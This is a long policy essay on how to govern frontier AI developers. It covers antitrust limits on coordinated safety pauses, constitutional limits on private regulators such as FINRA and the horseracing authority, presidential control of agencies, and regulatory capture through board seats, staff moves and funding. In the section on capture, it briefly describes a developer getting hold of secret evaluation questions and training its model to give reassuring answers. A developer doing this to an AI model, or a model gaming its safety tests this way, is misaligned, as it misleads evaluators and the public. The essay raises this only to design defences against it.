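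Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that notification, verification and penalties for defectors make a pause work but also prove that competitors made an agreement. Similarly, a deposit that each company forfeits if it releases an untested model could make testing the better choice for companies A and B in the worked example, but it would also put their agreement in writing.

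A court might not accept safety as a justification even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the Sherman Act's basic premise that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks judges might treat a monitored pause more favorably, since the people at risk from AI are mostly not customers of the companies. That is possible, but a company relying on this argument would risk years of litigation.

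### Amodei's waiver and the replies to it

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that for the companies to coordinate, the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

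Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), answered within days. The FTC enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. Speaking for himself, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He said the two together would protect those companies from challengers. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver just to talk.

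Four subscribers to AI services then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, in *Buist v. Anthropic*. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and treble damages (three times the customers' proven loss). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports and have no internal documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' supportive replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk.

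The plaintiffs still have to show there was an agreement. Several executives who said publicly that AI should slow down may simply share an opinion, and talks about safety need not include a deal on pace. But the suit has probably already made the problem worse, because lawyers will tell their clients not to ask for permission if asking can become evidence of guilt.

### What an exemption would change

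Government can offer three kinds of protection, which bind different parties. In guidance, the Justice Department and the FTC tell companies how they intend to apply the law. A safe harbour protects conduct that meets set conditions. An exemption takes conduct outside antitrust law. According to Mondaq, an agency can't create a new exemption by reinterpreting an old statute, so a waiver that stopped customers from suing would probably have to come from Congress.

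Guidance from the antitrust agencies is the easiest assurance to get, but the agencies can withdraw it. The Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks, and a similar statement could cover dangerous model behaviour. Stanley Woodward, who runs the department's Antitrust Division, has offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. In July 2026 the division relaunched its business review letters, which tell a company in advance whether the division intends to challenge a plan. A month later it withdrew one from 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). The two agencies had already withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024.

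Even guidance that lasts doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, although a court may find it persuasive. A favourable letter might have reassured the defendants in *Buist*, but it couldn't have prevented the suit.

Congress has given cooperating companies partial protection from antitrust lawsuits before. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't cover a pause. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests amending it to allow temporary, reviewable limits on output that respond to a specific danger.

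Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption from Congress but thought guidance would help. Because the Chamber is a business lobby, its panel might have been expected to favor an exemption. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another objected to letting antitrust agencies trade off competition against safety at all, because they have no expertise in safety and other interest groups would soon ask for the same treatment.

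A legal duty would work better than an antitrust exemption. Felstead argues that if a statute ordered developers to stop when a model crossed a specified threshold, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. An exemption would allow companies to cooperate but not require it, so a company that preferred to skip the tests could still do so, as it would in the worked example.

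Without either, the labs' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be safest legally if it only handled tests, accreditation and incident reports, and left each company to decide what to do with the results. Hassabis's idea that a standards body might coordinate a slowdown would be the hardest to carry out lawfully.

### Private bodies with public powers

A statute that required membership would carry a different legal risk. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, government may not give public power to a private body without supervising its use. According to one appeals court, quoted in Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*, a private body may "aid" an agency that keeps authority over the law, but it may not create the law or have full discretion over the rules.

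The nondelegation doctrine applies only to government power. A voluntary club such as the planned Authority gets its powers from its members' consent, so it is exempt from the doctrine but still exposed to antitrust suits. A body like FINRA, the private regulator of American brokers, is subject to the doctrine but protected from antitrust suits. Private regulators that fine developers under a federal licence, as Hadfield and Clark propose, would probably face nondelegation challenges too.

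#### Alpine's case against FINRA

A lawsuit by Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has tested how much supervision FINRA needs. In 2022, a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged unfair prices, and ordered it to stop and to repay more than $2.3 million. FINRA later concluded that Alpine had broken the order more than 35,000 times, and began a fast procedure to expel it. By then Alpine had filed its lawsuit, arguing among other things that Congress had unlawfully given government power to a private organisation.

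In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not use its fast procedure to expel Alpine before the SEC, which supervises FINRA, had reviewed the decision. An expelled broker can't lawfully trade, so the firm might close before a later review took place. FINRA changed its rules to require the earlier review. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's wider challenge, which left FINRA's structure intact but open to later challenges, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025).

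The case then went back to a trial judge, Beryl Howell, who dismissed all of it in April 2026. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that she found FINRA consistently subordinate to the SEC, since many of its actions have no legal effect without the SEC's approval. She ruled for FINRA on seven of Alpine's eight claims. The remaining claim was that firms facing FINRA's penalties have a right to a jury, which Howell said Alpine would have to take directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine had not filed an appeal by the day after the ruling.

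#### The horseracing authority

Congress copied part of FINRA's design in 2020 with the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act. The Act created a private non-profit authority to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under FTC supervision. Horse owners, trainers and several states have been suing ever since, and FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* traces the litigation.

The first dispute was over who makes the rules. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the FTC had too little control over the rules. Within weeks Congress amended the Act to let the FTC cancel, add to or modify any rule, which was modelled on the SEC's power over FINRA. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended Act accept this part of it.

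The appeals courts disagree about enforcement. The horseracing authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, carry out searches and impose fines, and the FTC can review a sanction only after the authority has imposed it. The Sixth Circuit upheld this arrangement again in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC could use its power over the rules to limit investigations. The Eighth Circuit had reached the same result in 2024. The Fifth Circuit disagreed on 11 June 2026 and struck down the enforcement provisions, reasoning that reviewing a sanction afterwards gives the FTC no control over the steps that lead to it. The judges were not convinced by the comparison with FINRA, because the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove its directors and cancel its registration, while the FTC can do none of these things to the horseracing authority.

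The Act remains in force in most places for now because the Fifth Circuit has put its own ruling on hold, but litigation has stopped enforcement in Louisiana and West Virginia. The states that lost in the Sixth Circuit have asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and the horseracing authority has signalled that it will ask the Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a scheme in which a private administrator helps a federal agency run a telephone subsidy, because the administrator only advised and the agency remained in control. The Sixth and Fifth Circuits each reconsidered the horseracing case in light of that ruling, and each reaffirmed its earlier conclusion.

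### What the charter must contain

A developer based in Texas could probably bring its challenge in the Fifth Circuit, so an AI body should be built to satisfy the strictest court. The cases suggest five provisions:

1. The supervising agency approves the body's rules before they take effect, and can add to, change or cancel them.
2. The agency can investigate developers and enforce the rules itself, and can direct or stop an investigation by the body.
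3. The agency can remove the body's directors and withdraw its legal recognition.
4. The agency reviews any expulsion, or any order to withdraw a model, before it takes effect.
5. The body explains how it calculates its fees, and developers can challenge the calculation in court.

The last provision comes from a case that the racetrack company Churchill Downs won in April 2026. It had received a bill of roughly $2 million under a formula based on prize money, and the court found the formula arbitrary. The horseracing authority has since switched to charging per start. An AI body that based its fees on computing power, for example, should expect a similar challenge from whichever company paid most.

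Congress would have to write the agency's powers into the statute, because a private charter can't give an agency new authority. Thomas's plan to put the Frontier Model Forum under a new agency provides much of what is needed, since the agency would have the final say over rules and penalties.

The fourth provision conflicts with the need for speed. A dangerous model could do great harm while an agency reviewed an order to withdraw it, but an order that took effect immediately could look like the expulsion the court stopped in Alpine's case. The safest solution is for the agency to issue emergency orders itself, on the body's advice. ARI's 72-hour emergency power would work similarly.

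The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* goes further and argues that people who run a private body with federal power are officers of the United States, whom only the president, a department head or a court may appoint. Both the Fifth Circuit and Judge Howell rejected versions of this argument. A cautious founder could still let the supervising agency appoint the directors, which would answer the objection but make the body less independent of the government in power.

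### Presidential control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the last century, Congress could make an agency partly independent by allowing the president to fire its leaders only for good cause. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), but overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The case concerned President Trump's firing of Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power and must therefore answer to the president (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). The ruling lets presidents fire the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

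The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, fared better on the same day, when the Court ruled that the administration had not given Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, the chance to argue her case when Trump fired her. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that decision as narrow. A founder would be unwise to assume that courts would treat an AI regulator like a central bank, especially if the regulator could fine companies and block products.

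Together, *Slaughter* and the nondelegation cases leave a private regulator little independence. A private body that uses public power must answer to an agency, and the agency's leaders must answer to the president. A president who wanted an AI body to treat a favoured developer leniently could tell the agency's head to reject a strict rule or remove one of the body's directors, and could fire the head for refusing.

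The statute can make such interference slower and easier to see. It can set deadlines for the agency's decisions, require written reasons when the agency rejects a rule, and allow courts to review those decisions. A new agency head would inherit the existing rules and could change them only in public. These safeguards are weaker than a guaranteed term of office, and they help least when officials do nothing about a breach.

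It should also be possible to give the president less control over fact-finding than over punishment. The nondelegation cases concern making and enforcing binding rules, and a private evaluator that only tests models and publishes the results does neither. If only the agency could fine a developer or stop a release, it wouldn't need to supervise the evaluators so closely. The president could still prevent a penalty, but the public would know that a model had failed. Governments similarly decide how to respond to what inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency report.

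### How a statute saved the accounting board

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is perhaps the closest existing equivalent to a supervised AI auditor. Congress created this private non-profit body in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The SEC appoints its members and, since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, can remove them at will.

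In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives tried to abolish the board and move its work to the SEC. They put the provision in President Trump's large tax and spending bill, which the House passed in May by a single vote. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, but a budget bill can pass with a simple majority if its contents are really about the budget. In June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that abolishing the board didn't qualify. The sponsors didn't have 60 votes, so the provision was dropped from the bill.

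A procedural rule saved the board, which is fairly weak protection. The statute also didn't protect the board's chair, Erica Williams, who resigned in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. Abolishing the board would have required an act of Congress, but the SEC, which oversees it, could replace its chair without one. An AI body with the same legal protections would probably outlast a hostile president, but under leaders chosen by that president's appointees.

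### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

CAISI, the US testing office, had less protection. President Biden's Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, days after Biden signed an executive order on AI. Congress had not passed a law creating it. The institute studied how to measure severe risks. In 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release, but it had no power to make either company cooperate.

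Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". Its new mission was to be the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and resist what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

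CAISI was still testing some frontier models in 2026, which suggests that technical work useful to both parties can outlast a change of government even without a statute. That year OpenAI also proposed giving it a central role in federal law. But a minister had redirected the office with an announcement, and he could have closed it almost as easily. A shared safety rule that depended on the office's original mission would have lost the body that maintained it within about 19 months.

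### Four legal footings compared

A founder can base a body on a contract among its members, an executive order, a statute or a treaty.

| Footing | Time to create | How it can end | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Months | A member leaves, or the members rewrite it | Antitrust suits, and no hold over outsiders |
| Executive order | Weeks to months | The president or a successor revokes it, in a day if they wish | It can't create new duties for companies without a law behind it |
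| Statute | Usually years, sometimes months after a scandal | Congress repeals it, normally with 60 votes in the Senate | Courts can strike down a bad design, and the president controls the agency |
| Treaty | Usually years | A government withdraws | It needs two thirds of the Senate, and usually a national law to bind companies |

Arrangements that can be set up quickly are usually less durable. The founders of the planned Authority hoped to open it within months, but any of them could leave. An executive order is quick only if the president's advisers agree, as the stalled White House order showed. Even a treaty, which is hard to make, is not especially hard to leave. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and American presidents have pulled out of arms control agreements without a Senate vote.

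A statute is the only one of the four that can directly compel an American company to join, and it is harder to undo than an executive order or a contract. Congress can also pass one quickly. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and the law creating the accounting board was in force by August 2002. Congress fixed the horseracing Act in about six weeks. In both cases legislators had a model or a clear defect to work from.

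This favours starting with a contract while preparing for a statute. The companies could agree on tests and incident reports now, make release decisions separately, and ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The contract could also commit them to transfer their test methods and records to a public body once Congress creates one. Meanwhile, somebody should draft the bill to create that body, including its powers over rules, investigations and directors. If Congress acts only after an AI disaster, it will be in a hurry and will probably pass whatever bill is ready.

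## Board seats, staff and money

Even when a well-drafted statute gives a rule-keeping body strong powers, the companies it governs can still have most of the influence over how it uses them. Its directors may hope for jobs at a developer, its staff may rely on developers for information, and developers may fund it. Capture is the steady shift of such a body towards the interests of the companies it governs.

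### How an industry can capture its regulator

The economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory of capture in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, because a government can do things for them that no company can do alone, such as keeping out new competitors. In the early 1930s, for example, American railways were losing business to trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one and so didn't compete with the trains. Protecting roads doesn't explain the difference, because a heavy truck does as much damage on either route.

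Mancur Olson (2008), in *collective action*, uses group size to explain why companies win even though voters greatly outnumber them. If ten companies share the gain from a favourable rule, each gets a tenth of whatever its own lobbying achieves, while each member of a group of a million would get only a millionth. Suppose a weak AI safety rule saves five developers $500 million a year and costs 340 million Americans $1 billion a year in expected harm. Each developer gains $100 million a year, enough to pay for many lobbyists, while each American loses about $3, too little to justify spending an evening reading the rule.

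Regulators also depend on companies for information. Officials who don't understand a technology ask people who do, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant companies supplying this expertise have their own interests. Academic experts aren't always independent either. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), one paper on AI policy had 17 authors, and five of them, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had ties to businesses that future rules might affect, which the paper didn't disclose.

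The prospect of a later job can influence an official without anyone offering a bribe. ProMarket (2021) includes jobs after office among the rewards an industry can organise for politicians. Regulators and company staff may also have similar educations, the same friends and the same sense of what is normal, so a strict rule starts to look unreasonable to both. Whoever controls the regulator's budget can cut it after an unwelcome decision.

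Ball notes that a regulator can be captured without corruption, and that AI companies aren't the only groups that might capture it. AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, teachers and doctors, among others, and their professional bodies could try to use a safety regulator to protect jobs.

### What would count as proof

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, two Harvard scholars, think people diagnose capture far too readily. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that researchers often infer it from the fact that somebody profited. Almost any rule makes some companies better off than others, so a search for winners will always find some. They ask for three things from anyone who claims that an industry has captured a regulator:

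1. An account of the public interest that is specific enough for critics to show that it is wrong.
2. Evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Evidence that the industry intended the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Suppose an AI standards body cuts a biology test from 30 days to 10. The public interest might be defined as finding at least 95 per cent of the dangerous capabilities that evaluators deliberately plant in practice models. If the shorter test still finds 95 per cent, perhaps because automation has made it faster, the change is not capture, even if it pleases developers. If the rate falls to 70 per cent, the second condition is met. Meeting the third would take evidence such as a memo showing that a developer sought the shorter test to meet a launch date, along with a record of its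 staff pressing the committee that made the change.

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition exceptionally demanding, and points to a footnote where Carpenter and Moss admit that perhaps no case meets it without controversy. They accept that they may miss some real cases, but think false alarms are more common. Their standard seems right for someone who wants to abolish an agency, but a founder choosing board rules can reasonably act on weaker evidence, since most safeguards against capture take little effort compared with rebuilding a captured body.

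Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off than with no regulation, from strong capture, where it is worse off. An AI body could still be worth repairing if its tests missed half of all dangerous models, but perhaps not if its certificates reassured the public so much that a better law failed to pass.

### Influence on AI policy so far

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports 17 expert interviews from January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. They showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

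| Route | Interviews, out of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Persuading officials that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research and supplying its computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of models and training data |
| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' respect for technical fame |
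| Media capture | 7 | Shaping what the press reports |

Most of the experts did not believe that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly about weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, the danger Stigler emphasised. The counts measure in how many interviews a route came up, not how often companies use it or how well it works.

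No expert suggested that companies were trying to control the structure of regulation itself. That finding is outdated now that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are designing their own standards body. One expert thought industry consensus was by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to it. That comment has become more relevant, since a joint standards body could produce such a consensus every few months.

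A newer and broader study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026) by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common mechanisms involved shaping public debate and evading existing law. The paper says it doesn't try to measure the extent of capture, and many of its instances would fail Carpenter and Moss's test. A company that breaks copyright law, for example, hasn't necessarily changed any regulator's policy.

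*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI consultations to test whether companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence. For comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the businesses' rate. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. It can't rule out influence through lobbying or private meetings, so a rule-keeping body should publish developers' written comments and a log of its meetings with them.

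### The Nasdaq dealers and their regulator

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded on it. In the early 1990s, dealers quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar and earned the spread, the gap between the price they offered to buy a share and the higher price they charged to sell it. For many shares they used only even eighths, such as 2/8 and 4/8, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. Odd eighths would have allowed a spread of 12.5 cents. A customer who bought 1,000 of these shares and sold them at unchanged quotes lost at least $250, when competition might have cut the loss to $125.

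The dealers needed no written agreement to maintain this very profitable convention, because they shared an outlook on how to trade. According to the SEC, traders testified that the convention was a tradition and the "professional" way to trade, and several had learned it from senior colleagues.

Two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed the missing odd eighths in price data. Newspapers reported their finding in May 1994, and the convention began to break down almost at once. The SEC later found that the NASD had known of facts pointing to the problem by 1990. The NASD had also failed to vigorously enforce its rules on honouring quoted prices and reporting trades.

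In August 1996 the SEC (1996) censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement. It moved its regulatory work into a subsidiary separate from the market, and people from outside the industry gained at least half the seats on its governing board.

The dealers clearly gained and the regulator clearly did not act, but it is less clear whether the dealers deliberately caused that inaction. The people running the NASD may have been so used to the convention that they saw nothing wrong with it. Outside directors are useful partly because they ask about practices that insiders no longer notice.

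### The inspection lists that went to KPMG

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects a sample of each large accounting firm's audits and doesn't reveal in advance which ones it has chosen. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, had done badly in these inspections. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet from the board's staff, and he brought confidential lists of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. Cynthia Holder, who still worked at the board, passed him more information and then joined KPMG too. Jeffrey Wada, a board employee who hoped for a job at the firm, leaked later lists.

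KPMG partners used the lists to review and improve the files that inspectors were about to see. Suppose 30 of a firm's 100 audits are faulty and inspectors choose 10 to examine. They should find about three faulty ones. If the firm knows which 10 and repairs them first, the inspectors find none, but about 27 faulty audits remain.

KPMG reported the leak in early 2017, after one of its partners raised the alarm, and dismissed the people involved. The SEC charged six people in January 2018. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to settle charges over the leak and over cheating by its staff in training exams. It also had to hire a consultant to review its ethics controls. The accounting board tightened access to its inspection plans, and the SEC had by then replaced all five board members.

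A cooling-off period bars people from certain related work for a time after they leave a job. The 2002 statute that created the accounting board barred former members from practising before the board for a year, and allowed similar limits on former staff. But it didn't stop an inspector from going straight to work for a firm he had inspected. An AI body should restrict such moves, at least for staff who know what it plans to test.

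The AI equivalent of the inspection list would be a set of secret test questions. A developer that obtained them could train its model to give reassuring answers. The body could let each evaluator see only part of a test, keep a record of who opened which files, and replace the relevant questions whenever someone left to work for a developer. It could also give different evaluators slightly different versions, so that it could trace a leaked copy to its source.

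### A board of 13

FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry representatives. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, report concerns that this isn't enough, because the board's priorities can shift as its public members' interests change ("composition drift").

Suppose an AI body has 13 directors, seven from the public and six from industry. One public director joins a developer's advisory council, and another invests in a start-up that depends on a developer's models. The website still lists seven public directors, but eight of the 13 directors now have ties to industry. Either change alone would have given directors with industry ties a majority of 7 to 6.

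If each public director has a 10 per cent chance of acquiring such a tie in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the seven will do so is 52 per cent. With nine public directors and four from industry, the public majority would be lost only if three or more public directors acquired ties, and the chance of that in a year is about 5 per cent. Moving two seats from industry to the public therefore makes the majority much safer, while still leaving developers enough seats to explain how a rule would affect their work.

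Thomas would give every member company a seat. With a dozen companies, the board would need 17 public directors, for a total of 29, to keep a public majority after two defections. It would be more practical for the companies to elect four representatives, with one seat reserved for smaller developers.

Developers should have no part in choosing the public directors. The supervising agency will probably have to appoint them or be able to remove them, for the legal reasons that arose in the horseracing cases, but the statute could require it to choose from lists drawn up by several outside organisations. The Council on Foreign Relations paper proposes reserved seats for allied governments and public interest groups. Some public directors also need enough technical knowledge to challenge the companies' experts, or their majority will give them little real control.

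A director who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please whoever decides on it, so a single long term is safer than two short ones. If nine public directors each served one nine-year term, with one term ending each year, a president could normally fill four of the nine seats in a four-year term. These terms offer limited protection where the agency can dismiss directors early. Long terms also give directors more time to form ties, so they should declare their income, investments and job negotiations every year.

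A public director should hold no shares in a frontier developer on joining the board, and should have taken no pay from one in the previous two years. Public directors could also be barred from working for one for two years after they leave. A public director who acquires a tie to a developer while serving should lose their vote that day. One industry director could also stop voting until the public director is replaced, so that companies never gain from a public vacancy.

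### Evaluators who could earn more at a lab

Cooling-off rules are harder to apply to staff, because the labs pay so much. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) mentions advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who has the same skills as the lab's employees, works beside them and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for a job there. If the lab's backers pay the evaluators competitively instead, the evaluators depend on the company they are checking.

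This probably underrates people's commitment to safety work, but a body can't count on every good evaluator accepting a large pay cut for ten years. An unpaid two-year ban would also discourage people from joining. A better rule might be one year of paid leave for anyone moving to a developer whose models they had tested. If ten people a year left on those terms and each received $300,000, the body would pay $3 million a year.

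A statute may have to impose the cooling-off period. Many frontier developers are based in California, whose law voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job. A private body that relied only on employment contracts might therefore be unable to enforce its cooling-off period in California, where it would be most needed.

Thomas would borrow safety researchers from the labs. They would provide current knowledge cheaply, but they will return to an employer with an interest in the result. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, would rotate lab staff through the groups that respond to dangerous findings, with rules on when they must recuse themselves, and would keep each group independent of the lab whose report it was handling. Similarly, a borrowed researcher could explain how a test works without voting on the pass mark.

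### Four ways to pay for the body

| Source of money | Who can cut it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Annual membership fee | Any member free to leave | The body avoids upsetting its largest payers |
| Compulsory levy | The legislature or the agency that approves the budget | Companies lobby for a low rate or challenge the formula in court |
| Endowment | Nobody, once donors have paid | Donors choose the founders, and the fund may own AI shares |
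| General taxation | The legislature, usually every year | A hostile government starves the body of money |

Voluntary fees are the weakest funding arrangement. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each paid a third of their planned Authority's costs, any of them could remove a third of its budget by leaving. FINRA is also funded by fees, but brokers have to pay them to keep trading.

A levy is legally enforceable and need not fall on the companies under inspection. The accounting board gets most of its money from the public companies whose accounts the auditors check, and much less from the auditors. An AI levy might likewise fall partly on large business customers, though these would be harder to define. If the levy were based on developers' current sales, the body would lose income whenever it held back a product. Using average sales over the previous three years would reduce that problem.

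An endowment protects a body from annual pressure but requires a lot of capital. At an annual spending rate of 4 per cent, a budget of $20 million needs an endowment of $500 million, and a budget of $100 million needs $2.5 billion. Matching FINRA's revenue would take about $40 billion. An ordinary stock market fund would also hold shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company, so the trustees would have to exclude those companies.

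Taxation is the most natural way to pay for public safety, but it leaves the work exposed to political change. CAISI, the US government's testing office, lost its original mission when a new administration took office, and a budget cut could have had a similar effect without any announcement. A levy fixed for five years at a time, with a reserve to cover a year's costs, would probably be the steadiest source of money for most of the work.

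### Keeping company money out of the standards

A Council on Foreign Relations proposal would split the body's work into three parts and fund each separately. Only neutral funders from outside the industry would pay the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that builds common AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as RAND for national security and the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights, would carry out the evaluations.

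They would also put several years of company funding and access to models, including models used only internally, into the same agreement. Suppose a developer promises $30 million a year for five years. Under separate contracts, it could keep paying, and enjoy the good publicity, while refusing access to its newest model. Or it could keep granting access but stop paying, leaving the evaluators without the staff to use it. A joint contract could treat either refusal as a breach of the whole agreement and make all remaining payments due at once. Evaluators who need a renewal would still have a reason to be gentle in the final year, though staggering the end dates for different developers would help reduce that pressure.

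Standards and measuring tools may be hard to separate, because people who write standards can require only what somebody can measure. If companies pay for the tools, they may build good ones for the risks they like to discuss and neglect the rest. The industry will then have narrowed the standards, even if neutral money pays for writing them. Wei and colleagues heard a similar concern about companies choosing the metrics for safety and fairness. The standard-writers should therefore control part of the budget for tools.

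It is also unclear how much funding is available from neutral sources. The plan gives no figure, but writing standards is fairly cheap. Forty specialists at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $20 million a year, which a few foundations or one modest government grant could cover. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 14 expert interviews, suggests that philanthropy could also start a body to watch for AI systems operating outside human control. It describes sustained funding from outside the industry as the most valuable structural step. Sustaining that funding will probably be harder than raising the initial money.

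But philanthropy isn't always neutral. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest private funders of AI safety work, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. Their grants may be well meant, but a rival developer could fairly object if those grants paid for the standards. Taken literally, the plan's rule that no dollar from an AI company should influence standards would also exclude tax revenue, because AI companies pay tax. A more workable test is whether any company or its investors could reduce or redirect the money.

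There is therefore probably enough money from neutral sources to write standards, but much less reason to expect enough to test every frontier model. Even the House bill that would pay for CAISI's tests is still a draft. Developers will probably have to provide most of the money for testing, which makes it more important that they can't withhold it or choose who receives it.

### Rules that smaller developers cannot afford

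Capture can also make rules too strict for companies that don't help write them. Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to control the entry of new rivals. Aidan Gomez of Cohere had something like this in mind when he called the leading American labs a "cartel".

Even a worthwhile safety rule can burden small companies more than large ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and the bank safety rules of 2010 led many smaller American banks to close or sell. If a set of AI tests cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but 4 per cent for one earning $500 million.

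Thomas gives the usual reply, that the rules would cover only frontier models, whose developers can afford the tests, and would exempt most start-ups. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said the worry about barriers to entry didn't apply to "billion-dollar training runs". Mehta would go further and scale each developer's duties to the capability and reach of its models, so that small and open-source projects avoid heavy compliance requirements.

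This is a good reply for most start-ups, but it doesn't fully answer Gomez. The companies most likely to challenge the leaders are those about to cross the threshold, and they would face the full cost just as they began to compete. Under Hassabis's benchmark thresholds, these could include quite small companies. And an exemption may not help a company much if banks and hospitals decide to buy only from accredited developers.

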